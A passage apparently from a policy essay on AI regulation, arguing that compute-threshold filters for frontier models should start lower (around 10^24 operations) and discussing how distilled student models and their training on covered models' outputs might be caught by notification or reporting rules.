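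Nobody examines the models that fall below a filter's threshold, so even good tests for models above 10^25 operations will miss a dangerous model that takes 5 × 10^24. The first filter should therefore have a lower threshold than the more demanding duties, and it should require little work. A filter at 10^24 operations would have covered all three example models, provided that Alibaba's original training counts towards the distilled one. Based on Epoch AI's counts in 2025, it would have covered between 33 models (the number known to be above 10^25) and about 324 (the number probably above 10^23). A regulator could manage a short notification for each of them, but not a full audit.

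Training a student model can take its developer as little as 10^19 operations, so no realistic compute filter would catch the model by counting that training alone. A law could require developers to say whether they trained on the outputs of a covered model, as New York's original definition in effect did. Anthropic's framework would instead rely on the teacher model's owner, giving companies channels for telling the government and one another about large-scale attempts to copy their models. These reports could reveal some unauthorised copying of closed models, but not distillation from an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers.
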